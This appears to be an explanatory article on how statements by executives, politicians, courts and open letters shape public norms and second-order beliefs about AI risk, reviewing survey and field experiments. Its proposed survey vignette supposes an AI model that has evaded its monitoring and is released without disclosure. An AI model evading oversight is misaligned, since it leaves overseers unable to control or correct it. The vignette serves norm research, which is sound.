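# How leaders' and spokespeople's statements shape public norms on AI risk

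## What a public norm on AI risk is and how it is measured

Public norms on AI risk are the expectations that members of a society share about how people, companies and governments should treat the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Those dangers range from faulty or misused products to the possibility that highly capable systems escape human control and cause human extinction. Some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some politicians, scientists and celebrities have repeated these warnings, and others have dismissed them. All of these speakers are elites, people whose office, expertise, wealth or fame gives their public statements a large audience. Researchers have studied whether elites' statements change public norms, and whether it matters who is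 speaking, but mostly on subjects other than AI.

### Attitudes, norms and beliefs about other people

Someone who thinks it would be wrong for a developer to release an AI system it cannot control has a personal attitude, even if nobody else agrees. The descriptive norm is what people believe most others do or think, for example that most developers hold such systems back. The injunctive norm is what people believe most others approve or disapprove of, for example that most of the public would condemn a company that released one. A second-order belief is any belief about what other people believe, such as a guess that seven in ten Americans think releasing such a system is wrong. Görges and Nosenzo (2020) explain in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* that injunctive norms rest on second-order beliefs, because a person who wants approval has to work out what others approve of.

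Descriptive and injunctive norms can influence behavior in opposite directions, so Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) argued for separating them in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. Most people disapprove of littering, yet they litter more where the ground is already dirty. If the public hears that every developer releases systems it cannot control, the practice may come to look normal even while most people still condemn it.

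Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, give the injunctive norm a mathematical form. Each action *a* open to a decision maker has a rating N(*a*) between −1, when people jointly recognise it as inappropriate, and 1, when they jointly recognise it as appropriate. The value of the action to the decision maker is then

u(*a*) = V(π(*a*)) + γN(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the money the action brings, V is what that money is worth to the person, and γ is the weight the person puts on complying with norms. In laboratory games over small sums, people gave up roughly $5 to act appropriately. A developer with billions at stake has a far larger first term, so even a strong norm may fail to stop a release. The decision maker's own opinion of the action does not appear in the formula at all. That is a simplification, since Görges and Nosenzo cite evidence that personal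 views and second-order beliefs each affect behaviour independently.

Four rules of this kind matter most in the public argument about AI: people may discuss extinction from AI seriously without being seen as cranks, developers should stop when their safeguards fail, government should set safety standards, and companies should keep their safety pledges. The first applies to almost anyone, at work or at dinner. Only a few companies and governments can keep or break the other three, and the public's part is to approve, complain or vote. Bystanders seem able to report a norm that governs someone else's choice. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) obtained stable ratings of how to share money whether they asked the person dividing it, the recipient or a disinterested third party.

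An executive may care less about the public's approval than about what engineers, investors and rivals think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people also prefer to follow a norm on condition that others follow it too. A developer that expects its competitors to release uncontrolled systems may therefore do the same, even if it sincerely agrees that nobody should.

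### Why an opinion poll does not measure a norm

Nearly everything known about public opinion on AI comes from questions about personal attitudes. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the polling questions in it concern what respondents know or judge about AI. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey of Americans on slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. Such a survey measures the share of people who favour a ban, but it does not measure whether they think their neighbours favour one or whether they would tell their neighbours their own view.

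People's own views can differ widely from what they believe others think. Görges and Nosenzo describe an experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues ran with young husbands in Saudi Arabia, where a woman typically needed a male guardian's permission to work outside the home. Nearly 90% of the men thought it appropriate for women to do so, but a large majority underestimated how many others agreed. A poll of the men's own views would have suggested that the norm favoured women's work and missed this misperception. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people misjudge what most people think. When the researchers told a random half of the husbands the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

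A public act can also correct such a mistake without changing anyone's opinion. Before the British government imposed its lockdown in 2020, most people privately approved of keeping their distance and not shaking hands, but believed that most others did not. Görges and Nosenzo report a study by Galbiati and colleagues in which the law quickly corrected people's beliefs about others but did not change their own views. A poll of attitudes before and after would have shown no effect. The same could happen with AI if most people already want developers to stop when safeguards fail but each thinks few others agree. Dreksler and colleagues point out that climate researchers already track both actual and perceived support for action, and suggest similar work on AI.

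Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to whether a norm exists. A developer might delay a model because it fears public disapproval, because it fears a lawsuit, or because the model does not work yet. Görges and Nosenzo make the same argument about women's employment, where discrimination, childcare and personal preference can each produce the same pattern as a norm.

### Asking, paying and watching

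The simplest way to measure an injunctive norm is to ask people how most others would rate an action. This is cheap and fits into an ordinary survey. But working out what others think takes effort, and respondents who are not rewarded for it may report their own view instead. Some also have a motive to misreport what others think. For example, a person who never wears a mask on the bus may claim that other people do not mind.

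Krupka and Weber paid participants to guess how others would rate the social appropriateness of an action. Their 199 participants read about a person dividing $10 with a stranger and rated every possible division on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then drew one action at random, and participants whose rating matched the most common one in the session earned an extra $5 or $10. This rewarded participants mainly for knowing what everyone recognises as proper, rather than for reporting their own moral views.

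Some participants read a version in which the divider started with all $10 and could give. Others read one in which both people started with $5 and the divider could give or take. Both versions allowed the same final splits, and participants rated an equal split as most appropriate in both. But leaving the stranger with $2 scored −0.44 when the divider gave $2 and −0.67 when the divider took $3. Krupka and Weber would have missed this difference if they had asked only for the best action.

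A survey could describe a company whose new AI model has evaded its monitoring, and ask people to rate shutting the model down, delaying it, releasing it to a few customers, and releasing it to everyone without disclosing the problem. Over time, the public might still rate the shutdown highest but become much more tolerant of the undisclosed release. That would be norm erosion, a decline in how much people disapprove, or are expected to disapprove, of breaking a norm.

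In the Krupka-Weber task, people can earn the payment by coordinating on something unrelated to norms. Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by attaching oversized smiling faces to one end of the scale. According to Görges and Nosenzo, the faces made little difference where a clear norm existed but pulled answers towards them where none did. Rules about AI are recent and disputed, so the method may be least reliable there. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of giving and taking in an online study of 751 Americans, using several methods. Every method reproduced the original difference, and payment had no significant effect on the ratings. About half of those given the Krupka-Weber task misunderstood it at first. Simply asking people how socially appropriate they found each action predicted real choices best, but Huffman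 and colleagues warn against relying on this where norms are controversial, because people may give their personal opinions or the answers they think sound respectable.

In opinion matching, one group states its own views, and researchers pay a second group, or the same one, for correctly guessing the most common answer. This measures both attitudes and second-order beliefs, which a test for pluralistic ignorance needs. Researchers cannot reward truthful answers in the first step, however, because they cannot check them. If people give socially acceptable answers instead of their real views, the payments reward guesses that match those answers.

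Under any of these methods, an average can hide opposing norms. In rural Kenya, Fromell and colleagues found wide disagreement over whether villagers ought to share their savings. On closer analysis, it came from distinct groups, with older and poorer people upholding a sharing norm and others upholding the opposite norm. Similarly, if Democrats and Republicans held opposite norms about AI regulation, the national average would not describe either party's norm.

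Researchers can also study behaviour by offering the same choice in private and in front of an audience, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with donations to an anti-immigrant organisation. They treat the difference between private and public choices as a sign of how much disapproval people expect. For example, someone might support a pause in AI development anonymously but not under their own name. The difference depends on the audience, so a result obtained in front of fellow students may not hold in front of an employer.

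### What a survey experiment can show

Researchers usually run a survey experiment to learn whether a statement changes any of these quantities. They randomly assign respondents to read different texts and compare the answers, so they can attribute differences beyond chance to the texts. They isolate the effect of the speaker by keeping the wording the same and changing only the name of the person it is attributed to.

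A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% among people at a Harvard talk and discussion. But these people had chosen to attend, and the comparison alone cannot show how much of the shift in attitudes came from the arguments, the occasion, or answering the same question twice.

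Experimenters usually report their results in percentage points. In a field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 139 visitors returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. Where the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish, 41% dropped the handbill; where they had cleaned it, 11% did. The effect is 30 percentage points, although the rate itself nearly quadrupled. With shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

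√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. Here the groups numbered 58 and 81, which gives an interval of roughly 16 to 45 points if one treats each visitor as independent. Some effect is very likely, and its size is quite uncertain.

Another result from the same experiment is inconclusive. In the clean garage, 6% of visitors littered after seeing a stranger drop a handbill, compared with 14% of those who had not seen this. Cialdini and colleagues had predicted this drop because a lone offender draws attention to how clean the place is. But the interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so the data neither establish the effect nor rule it out.

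The same arithmetic applies to surveys on AI, where the effects are smaller. If 2,000 people are split evenly between two texts and about half of each group agree with a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is a little over 4 points, so a true effect of 3 points can easily go undetected. Within a party that makes up a third of the sample, the margin is nearly 8 points.

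An experiment can give a precise but misleading estimate of a message's effect if respondents encountered the message beforehand, a problem called pretreatment. If most respondents have already heard AI executives warn of extinction, those who read the warning again may answer just like those who don't, even if the original warnings changed both groups' views. A null result would then show only that one more repetition had no detectable effect.

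Some people answer surveys to show loyalty to a side, whatever they believe. This is called expressive responding, and it tends to exaggerate measured effects, because putting a politician's name above a text can change people's answers without changing their beliefs. Paying respondents for accuracy can discourage it on questions about what others think, but not on questions about their own opinions.

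Many survey experiments measure the outcome minutes after people read the text, when it is freshest in their minds, but a norm has to last through weeks of ordinary conversation and competing messages. The Saudi study is unusual because it followed up after four months and measured behavior as well as survey answers.

### How a statement can act

A public statement about AI danger can signal what other people think. A listener who hears a famous executive speak soberly about extinction may infer that more people take the idea seriously than she thought, and feel freer to raise it without changing her own estimate of the risk. The statement can also act as a party cue, showing that a party or its leader supports or opposes something, and followers may adopt that position. As testimony, it gives listeners a reason to change their minds about the danger itself, and its influence depends on source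 credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy they consider the speaker. It can also act as permission to break a norm, as when a company's leader disregards a safety pledge and others conclude that they could drop theirs without serious consequences. One speech may have several of these effects at once, and researchers can tell them apart only by measuring attitudes, beliefs about others and public conduct separately.

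## How a public statement changes beliefs about what others think

People who keep an opinion to themselves for fear of disapproval may start to voice it once a statement or an election result makes it look more popular. An observer who counts only what people say could easily mistake this for a change of opinion.

### The cost of speaking

A simplified model, meant only as an illustration, makes the logic explicit. Suppose a person holds a view and would get a benefit *b* from stating it, such as the relief of being honest or the hope of persuading someone. Let *s* be the cost she would bear if every listener disapproved, and *q* the share of listeners she believes would approve. She speaks if

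*b* > *s*(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is the disapproval she expects. Her view itself is fixed, and only her guess about other people can change.

Suppose *s* = 1 and *b* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the people who hold the view. If they all believe that 30% of listeners approve, only those with a benefit above 0.7 speak, which is 30% of them. If news convinces them that 60% approve, the threshold drops to 0.4 and 60% of them speak. The number of people defending the view in public doubles, even though nobody new has adopted it. The effect is smaller when the penalty from disapproval is smaller. With *s* = 0.5, the same news raises the share who speak from 65% to 80%, and with *s* = 0 it has no effect.

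Silence can also keep people from correcting a mistaken estimate of what others think. Suppose 60% of a town holds the view, but everyone there thinks only 30% do. Then only 30% of the holders speak, or 18% of the town, and people who judge local opinion by what they hear have no reason to raise their estimate. It may take something as public as a vote to correct it.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, develop a fuller model of this kind. In it, people do not know whether a view is common or rare, and they receive a public signal that is right with probability μ. The signal is uninformative at μ = 1/2 and conclusive at μ = 1. For example, someone who thinks it equally likely that 30% or 60% of people share a view will expect 45%. A signal pointing to 60% raises that expectation to 57% if it is right nine times in ten, but only to 48% if it is right six times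 in ten. So a statement that everyone hears may still change expectations little if few people take it as good evidence of what others think.

### An offer to donate, in private and in public

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the idea on hostility to immigrants, which many Americans hesitate to express. Between August and October 2018, a survey company recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Each participant read three facts about local history and politics. For one of these, a random half read that Donald Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the rest read that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true, because the metropolitan area includes six other counties.

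The researchers then offered to give $1 to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants to cut both legal and illegal immigration. To make the group's position clear, they quoted its founder's opinion that European-American society needs a European-American majority to survive. The donation cost participants nothing, and anyone who authorised it received an extra $1.

Everyone knew the results would go on a website open to the other participants from the area. Half of them read that the site would show only percentages. The other half read that it would show their individual decisions, and that the survey company already had their names and email addresses. The researchers never published names, but they worded the message so that people would expect their names to appear.

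Among people who had read about Clinton's victory, 30% authorised the donation in private and 20% in public. Among those who had read about Trump's, 31% did so in private and 33% in public. The news about Trump made no detectable difference to how many people authorised the donation in private, but it removed the reluctance to do so in public.

Bursztyn and colleagues first ran this experiment in the two weeks before the 2016 election, with 458 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All lived in one of eight states that a forecasting site considered certain to vote for Trump, and a randomly chosen half read this forecast. In the public condition, the researchers warned participants that a member of the team might contact them about their answers. In the week after Trump's unexpected victory, the researchers repeated the offer without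 the forecast and analysed the answers of 166 people who had taken part before. The 2016 results, shown here beside those for 2018, come from the online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream*.

| What participants knew | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the election, no forecast | 54% | 34% |
| 2016, before the election, forecast of a certain Trump win in their state | 47% | 46% |
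| 2016, week after the election, no forecast | 49% | 48% |
| 2018, Clinton won Pittsburgh's county | 30% | 20% |
| 2018, Trump won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The 2016 results are weaker evidence than they look in the table. Each figure comes from only about 80 to 110 people, and the rise in public donations from 34% to 48% after the election could be chance (p = 0.06). The audience was also a researcher, and a state-level forecast is a poor guide to a researcher's opinions. The Pittsburgh experiment had about 400 people in each group and used neighbours as the audience. The news about Trump narrowed the gap between private and public donations there by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21.

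The Pittsburgh experiment alone cannot show whether Trump's victory made the donation more acceptable or Clinton's made it less so, because every participant read about one or the other. Bursztyn and colleagues rely on the 2016 data to settle this. In that data, participants who were given no forecast were already reluctant to donate in public, and evidence of Trump's popularity removed that reluctance.

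The experiment rules out a large shift in private attitudes but not a small one, because the interval for the difference in private donations in Pittsburgh runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 7. A single sentence about an old election result was also unlikely to change anyone's mind about immigration, though months of campaign speeches might have. In Kellogg Insight's *When People Think Their Neighbors Support Trump* (2019), Egorov stresses that the research neither looked for nor found evidence that Trump's rhetoric made people more xenophobic, and that nobody knows whether a change in what people say eventually changes what they believe.

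### Did beliefs about others cause the change?

After the donation decision, Bursztyn and colleagues asked participants what share of Pittsburgh voters would agree with anti-immigrant statements. The average guess was 42.6% among those who had read about Clinton's victory and 50.1% among those who had read about Trump's. The model requires this shift in *q*. But people who have just donated to an anti-immigration group may justify their choice by overstating how many voters agree with such statements, so the researchers treat this result with caution.

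They also estimate that each extra point of perceived support raised public donations by 2.3 points. In the illustration above, with *s* = 1, each point could add at most one point. Perhaps disapproval weighed more heavily than in the illustration, or many willing donors were already close to donating openly. The news about Trump may also have worked partly through something other than beliefs about immigration. For example, some people see Trump as a champion of self-interest, and his popularity might have made it more acceptable to take a dollar for an unpleasant cause.

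A further experiment, in February 2017, left out Trump's popularity. The researchers told some participants that a very large proportion of respondents in an anonymous survey wanted to bar Muslims from public office. They then offered participants the chance to donate to an anti-Muslim organisation. Among those not told about the survey, 41% donated in private and 29% in public. Among those told, 35% donated in private and 37% in public. The pattern matches the other experiments, though the gap among those not told was only weakly significant (p = 0.10). It suggests that the popularity of the opinion matters, rather than anything peculiar to Trump.

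Participants in these experiments learned how many people had voted for Trump, would vote for him, or held a particular opinion. None of the experiments tested a speech. The campaign mattered because Trump had proposed a border wall and a ban on Muslims entering the country, so a vote for him was evidence of the voter's view of those proposals. Experiments that show people Trump's posts about elections instead test what a leader's words do by themselves.

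### How listeners judge the speaker

So far, the penalty *s* has stayed fixed while beliefs about the audience changed. But listeners may also punish a speaker less when they think his view is popular where he lives, even if they reject it themselves. In Bursztyn and colleagues' full model, this happens because listeners try to infer what he believes. Only a sincere believer would express a view that is unpopular in his town, but a speaker who expresses a popular one might be going along with his neighbours, so listeners punish him less.

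In November 2018, the researchers recruited 1,830 Americans who had identified as Democrats. They matched each one with a Pittsburgh participant who had authorised the anti-immigration donation, and asked the Democrat to split $2 with that person. They randomly varied whether Democrats were told that Trump or Clinton had won the donor's area, and whether they were told that the donor had expected the decision to be private or public. The researchers did not mention the $1 bonus, because Democrats might then have thought the donor was motivated by money.

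The Democrats gave private donors an average of $0.78 whichever candidate had won the area. They gave public donors $0.81 in an area that Clinton had won and $0.88 in an area that Trump had won. The difference is only 7 to 10 cents, and the comparison with public donors in a Clinton area is borderline (p = 0.051). The share of Democrats who gave nothing differed much more, at 8% for public donors in a Trump area and 18% to 22% in the other three groups.

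The Democrats were less lenient towards private donors in Trump areas than towards public ones. This counts against another explanation, that they blamed the donor less because he had absorbed his belief from everyone around him, since that would excuse private donors equally. A smaller experiment in the online appendix also counts against it. Americans who opposed a ban on minarets, the towers beside mosques, divided $3 with a young Swiss man. They gave him $1.03 on average when they knew nothing of his views, and $0.69 when they learned that he supported Switzerland's ban. If they also learned that 57.5% of Swiss respondents agreed with him, they gave $0.92. When the researchers also stressed that he had answered anonymously, they gave $0.70, about the same as when they hadn't been told how popular his view was.

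In the simplified model, news that raises *q* can therefore also lower *s*, the penalty from full disapproval. If *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and *s* falls from 1 to 0.8, the share who speak rises from 30% to 68%, rather than the 60% it would reach if *s* stayed at 1. But public speech then becomes a worse guide to private belief, because some people may be saying what they think their neighbours want to hear.

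### What a court ruling tells people about one another

Court decisions can change beliefs about public opinion, as election results can, even though courts don't count opinions the way elections roughly do. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples throughout the United States the right to marry.

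Before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage, researchers ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One group read an invented expert opinion that the Court would very likely rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and the other read that such a ruling was very unlikely. People who expected a favourable ruling perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and became more supportive themselves.

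Tankard and Paluck then surveyed a different sample of 1,063 people five times in the months around the real decision. After it, people perceived more public support for same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. A separate data set, which compared different people before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern. So did both liberals and conservatives, as the research team reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*

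The two studies disagree about personal attitudes. The experiment tested only one message, and the repeated surveys had no comparison group, because everyone in the country heard about the ruling. Still, perceived support rose suddenly right after the decision, so the ruling is the most likely cause. It is less clear how much people learned from the judges and how much from the crowds, the headlines and their friends' reactions.

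Attitudes may also have moved in opposite directions in different places. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* describes research that compared states over a longer period. Anti-gay bias fell faster after states legalised same-sex marriage. In the 15 states that had not done so, it rose immediately after the Supreme Court imposed the change nationally. Hehman, one of the researchers, suggests that support in those states was not yet high enough for a majority to accept the ruling. Such a split could easily go undetected in a national sample of about a thousand people, since some of the changes would cancel out.

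The researchers suggest that people may treat the ruling as evidence of public opinion because they see the Court as knowledgeable, trustworthy and aware of which way opinion is moving. On this account, the ruling is a signal with a high μ, because a cautious court would not have gone so far without public support. A major ruling is also hard to miss, so each person can assume that her neighbours have heard of it and know that she has too, which makes it safer to mention.

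But people do not always read a ruling this way. In 2022 the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and a survey of the same people before and after the decision found that they came to perceive more public support for abortion. The ruling had no detectable direct effect on their own opinions. A plausible reason is that the news was full of protests against the ruling, which were better evidence of public opinion than the judges' votes. What people infer from an announcement therefore depends partly on how they see others react to it.

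### Open letters on AI risk

Like an election, an open letter shows that a number of people share a view. Some signatories may also be respected enough that others trust their sense of where opinion is heading, as with a court ruling. Examples are the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and the 2026 letter from employees of AI companies. In the model's terms, such a letter could raise *q* for someone who privately worries about AI but expects to seem foolish if she says so.

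The people who sign are not a sample of the public, however. A letter from a few hundred AI scientists is fairly good evidence of what AI scientists think, or at least of what many of them are willing to sign, but weak evidence of what a reader's relatives or her colleagues at an insurance firm think. It may therefore embolden a graduate student in machine learning and do nothing for the insurance worker. An employee of a frontier developer may already know that many colleagues agree with her, but she could lose her job by speaking, so her *s* is high. It also depends mostly on a few managers, whom a letter from her peers may not reassure.

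Replies to a statement also affect these beliefs. If politicians and executives loudly mock a letter, people who never read it may conclude that most of the public finds the idea ridiculous. Their *q* would then fall, much as protests against the abortion ruling seem to have outweighed the effect of the ruling itself.

All of this assumes that people misjudge each other's views on AI. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Mildenberger and Tingley treat the accuracy of people's beliefs about others' opinions on climate change the same way. A letter can't correct worried people's estimates of how many others worry about AI if those estimates are already right, or get them to speak up if they already talk about it freely.

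No published study appears to have measured whether a warning about AI danger changes what people think others believe about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes close, but it reports only respondents' own views: their estimates of the risk, their confidence in those estimates, and whether the risk should be a global priority. The estimates rose less among people who already knew the subject well.

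An open letter may make people more willing to voice concern about AI in public by raising their estimate of how many others share it, even if their private view of the danger stays the same. This prediction is untested, but the Pittsburgh design would be a good way to test it. Researchers could show a random half of participants a letter with its list of signatories, then offer to donate on each participant's behalf to a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Participants would respond either in private or in front of neighbours. Researchers would also need to ask participants how dangerous they think AI is and what they think others believe, and could pay them for accurate guesses about others. If the prediction is right, the letter would increase donations in public but not in private.

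Such a study would have to be large. With 1,600 people, Bursztyn and colleagues could detect a 12-point change in the gap between private and public donations, but a letter about AI would probably have a smaller effect than news of who won a local election. Researchers would need about 10,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change with similar data.

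## How party leaders move their followers

An open letter may change what people say about AI in public without changing their private opinions. A party leader's statement can change those opinions too, because many followers adopt the leader's position. Political scientists have run many experiments on these party cues, usually by telling voters where a leader stands on a policy such as the minimum wage and then asking what they think. Almost all of these experiments measure personal attitudes, so they provide little direct evidence about norms.

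### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes a person's opinion only if she receives it (comes across it and understands it) and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting those that come from the other side or clash with their values, and they reject them. People who pay little attention miss most messages and have little basis for rejecting the few that reach them.

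The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once received. Suppose a Republican president campaigns for a tax cut, and consider only Democratic voters. With invented numbers:

| Attention to politics | Receives the message | Accepts it if received | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
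| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

People in the middle group change their views about twice as often as people in either of the other groups, because they hear enough of what leaders say to be influenced but know too little to resist it much.

This result depends on how widely the message is heard. If the president repeats it until it reaches 80% of the least attentive Democrats, 95% of the middle group and all of the most attentive, the chances become 0.64, 0.57 and 0.20 respectively, so the least attentive now move most. The same words could therefore win over quite different people in a specialist podcast interview than in a televised address.

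Republicans have little reason to resist their own president. If they accept his message 80% of the time at every level of attention, then with the original reception rates, the probability of both receiving and accepting it is 0.16 for the least attentive, 0.48 for the middle group and 0.72 for the most attentive. Attentive voters of the two parties should therefore move together when the parties' leaders agree and apart when they disagree. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. While leaders of both parties backed the war, support rose with political attention among both liberals and conservatives. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war.

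Zaller also argued that most people have no fixed opinion to report and instead answer a survey question from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. A question that names a leader brings that leader's position to mind, so answers given right afterwards may overstate how much the leader has changed people's thinking.

### Trump on both sides of an issue

When a Republican voter agrees with a Republican leader, she may be following him, or she may already have held the same conservative view. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, could separate these explanations because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his first presidential campaign, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. The issues included abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, according to BYU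 News' *Does political party trump ideology*.

A control group gave its opinions without any mention of Trump. A second group read that Trump had expressed liberal positions, such as support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and then answered the same questions. A third group read that he had expressed conservative positions. If Republicans cared mainly about conservative policy, reading the liberal statements should have either had no effect on their answers or made them less supportive of the liberal positions.

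In Barber and Pope's study, many respondents followed Trump whether he backed a liberal policy or a conservative one. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The conservatives accepted liberal policies when Trump's name was attached, which is evidence against the view that ideology drives party loyalty. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than any ideological principle does.

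Zaller's model is a reason for caution about the finding on political knowledge. Everyone in a survey experiment reads the message, so reception is close to 1 at every level of attention, and only acceptance differs. With the acceptance rates in the table, the least attentive would move most, as Barber and Pope found. Outside the survey, many of these people would never have heard what Trump thought about the minimum wage.

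Respondents may also have agreed with Trump to show support for him rather than to give their views on the policy (expressive responding), since agreeing had no consequences for them. Trump is an unusual case because few leaders endorse policies against their party's usual line, though a weaker effect of the same kind appeared among Democrats who read about Barack Obama's positions. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, a follow-up to the experiment, found that on issues people consider important, they resist cues that go against their party's line and more readily follow cues that fit it.

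### Letters from state legislators

A field experiment avoids some of these problems, because voters do not know that anyone is studying their reaction. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) persuaded eight Democratic legislators in one Midwestern state to let chance decide what they wrote to their constituents. The researchers first looked for positions that each legislator held and that were likely to be unpopular in the district. They surveyed voters by telephone, and the legislators then wrote to them on official letterhead, each letter covering an issue on which the recipient did not already agree with the legislator. A week after the letters arrived, the researchers asked for the voters' opinions again in a survey that appeared unrelated.

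In 2013 a legislator sent letters to a random half of 1,146 voters, and researchers re-interviewed 395 of the 1,146. Voters who were sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue it discussed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12 points. The letter gave short arguments, so voters might have been persuaded by his reasons or simply deferred to him.

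The other seven legislators took part in a 2014 experiment designed to distinguish between these. It covered 17 issues, including marijuana, school vouchers and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. Some voters received a letter about the legislator's background and local services that took no position on the issues. Others received the same letter with the legislator's position on an issue and a sentence or two of bland justification, such as that a state pension plan would benefit many residents. A third group received the position with several paragraphs of argument appealing to their values.

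The short letters moved voters by 0.039 and the long ones by 0.022, on a scale where 0 means disagreement with the legislator, 0.5 means no opinion and 1 means agreement. Only the effect of the short letters differs reliably from zero. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance, so the results don't show that arguments backfired, but there is no sign that they helped.

These shifts are small, partly because many voters never took in the letter. Those who received a position were only 11 to 14 percentage points more likely than the rest to know where their legislator stood. If the letters worked solely through the people who learned the position from them, those people moved by an average of 0.16 to 0.36 on the same scale, a substantial part of the distance from disagreement to having no opinion. This estimate is rough, since someone can absorb a message and later forget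 who sent it. But it shows how the average effect can be weak because few people take in a message, even when those who do are fairly likely to accept it.

Voters who had disagreed with the position in their legislator's letter rated the legislator no lower than did comparable voters whose letter took no position, and the data rule out a drop in ratings of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaders who expect to lose supporters by taking an unpopular stand may be more cautious than they need to be, at least on issues like these. Broockman and Butler expect voters to react differently on moral questions that touch their core values.

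The experiment was not strictly a test of party cues, because the legislators preferred to leave their party out of the letters and only about a fifth of the control group had heard of their legislator. The voters were deferring to someone who held an office and seemed to know the subject. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler predicts larger effects for a president or a member of Congress. More people would notice a president's position, but many would already have an opinion of him, and those who dislike him might move the other way.

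### Do arguments still count after the leader has spoken?

Voters who follow a leader might also stop listening to the other side's reasons. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found something close to this in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*. They ran survey experiments on drilling for oil and gas and on the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some undocumented immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Respondents read arguments for and against each policy, and the researchers varied the strength of the arguments on each side.

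They also varied what people read about the parties. Some respondents read nothing about them. Others read that Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions but were not far apart, with members of each party on both sides. A third group read that the parties were far apart and that most members stood with their own party. When the parties seemed close, people tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party's position. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their party regardless of which side had the better argument. They also became more confident in their opinions, even though those opinions depended less on the merits of the policy.

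Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested a closely related idea much more widely, using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some American partisans read a message with arguments and evidence, some were told that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some received both. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, often by more than the message did. But the message had as much effect on people who were told their leader disagreed with it as on people who were not.

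To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose 50% of a party's voters support a policy, an argument in its favour raises support by 4 points, and news that the leader opposes it lowers support by 8.

| | No argument | Argument in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's position not mentioned | 50% | 54% |
| Leader opposes the policy | 42% | 46% if the argument keeps its force, 42% if the leader's word shuts it out |

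Suppose a party leader's opposition would cut support for a policy from 50% to 42%, but a campaigner's argument brings it back to 46%. The argument has recovered half the loss, though the campaigner, seeing only the fall from 50% to 46%, might conclude that loyal partisans ignored her. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results fit this example. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that partisans treated the leader's cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under several additional checks.

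The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand varied whether people knew one leader's position, while Druckman and colleagues varied how far apart the two parties seemed. Druckman and colleagues also measured the influence of arguments by whether a strong one beat a weak one. People can learn that Biden opposes a policy without concluding that the whole country has split over it.

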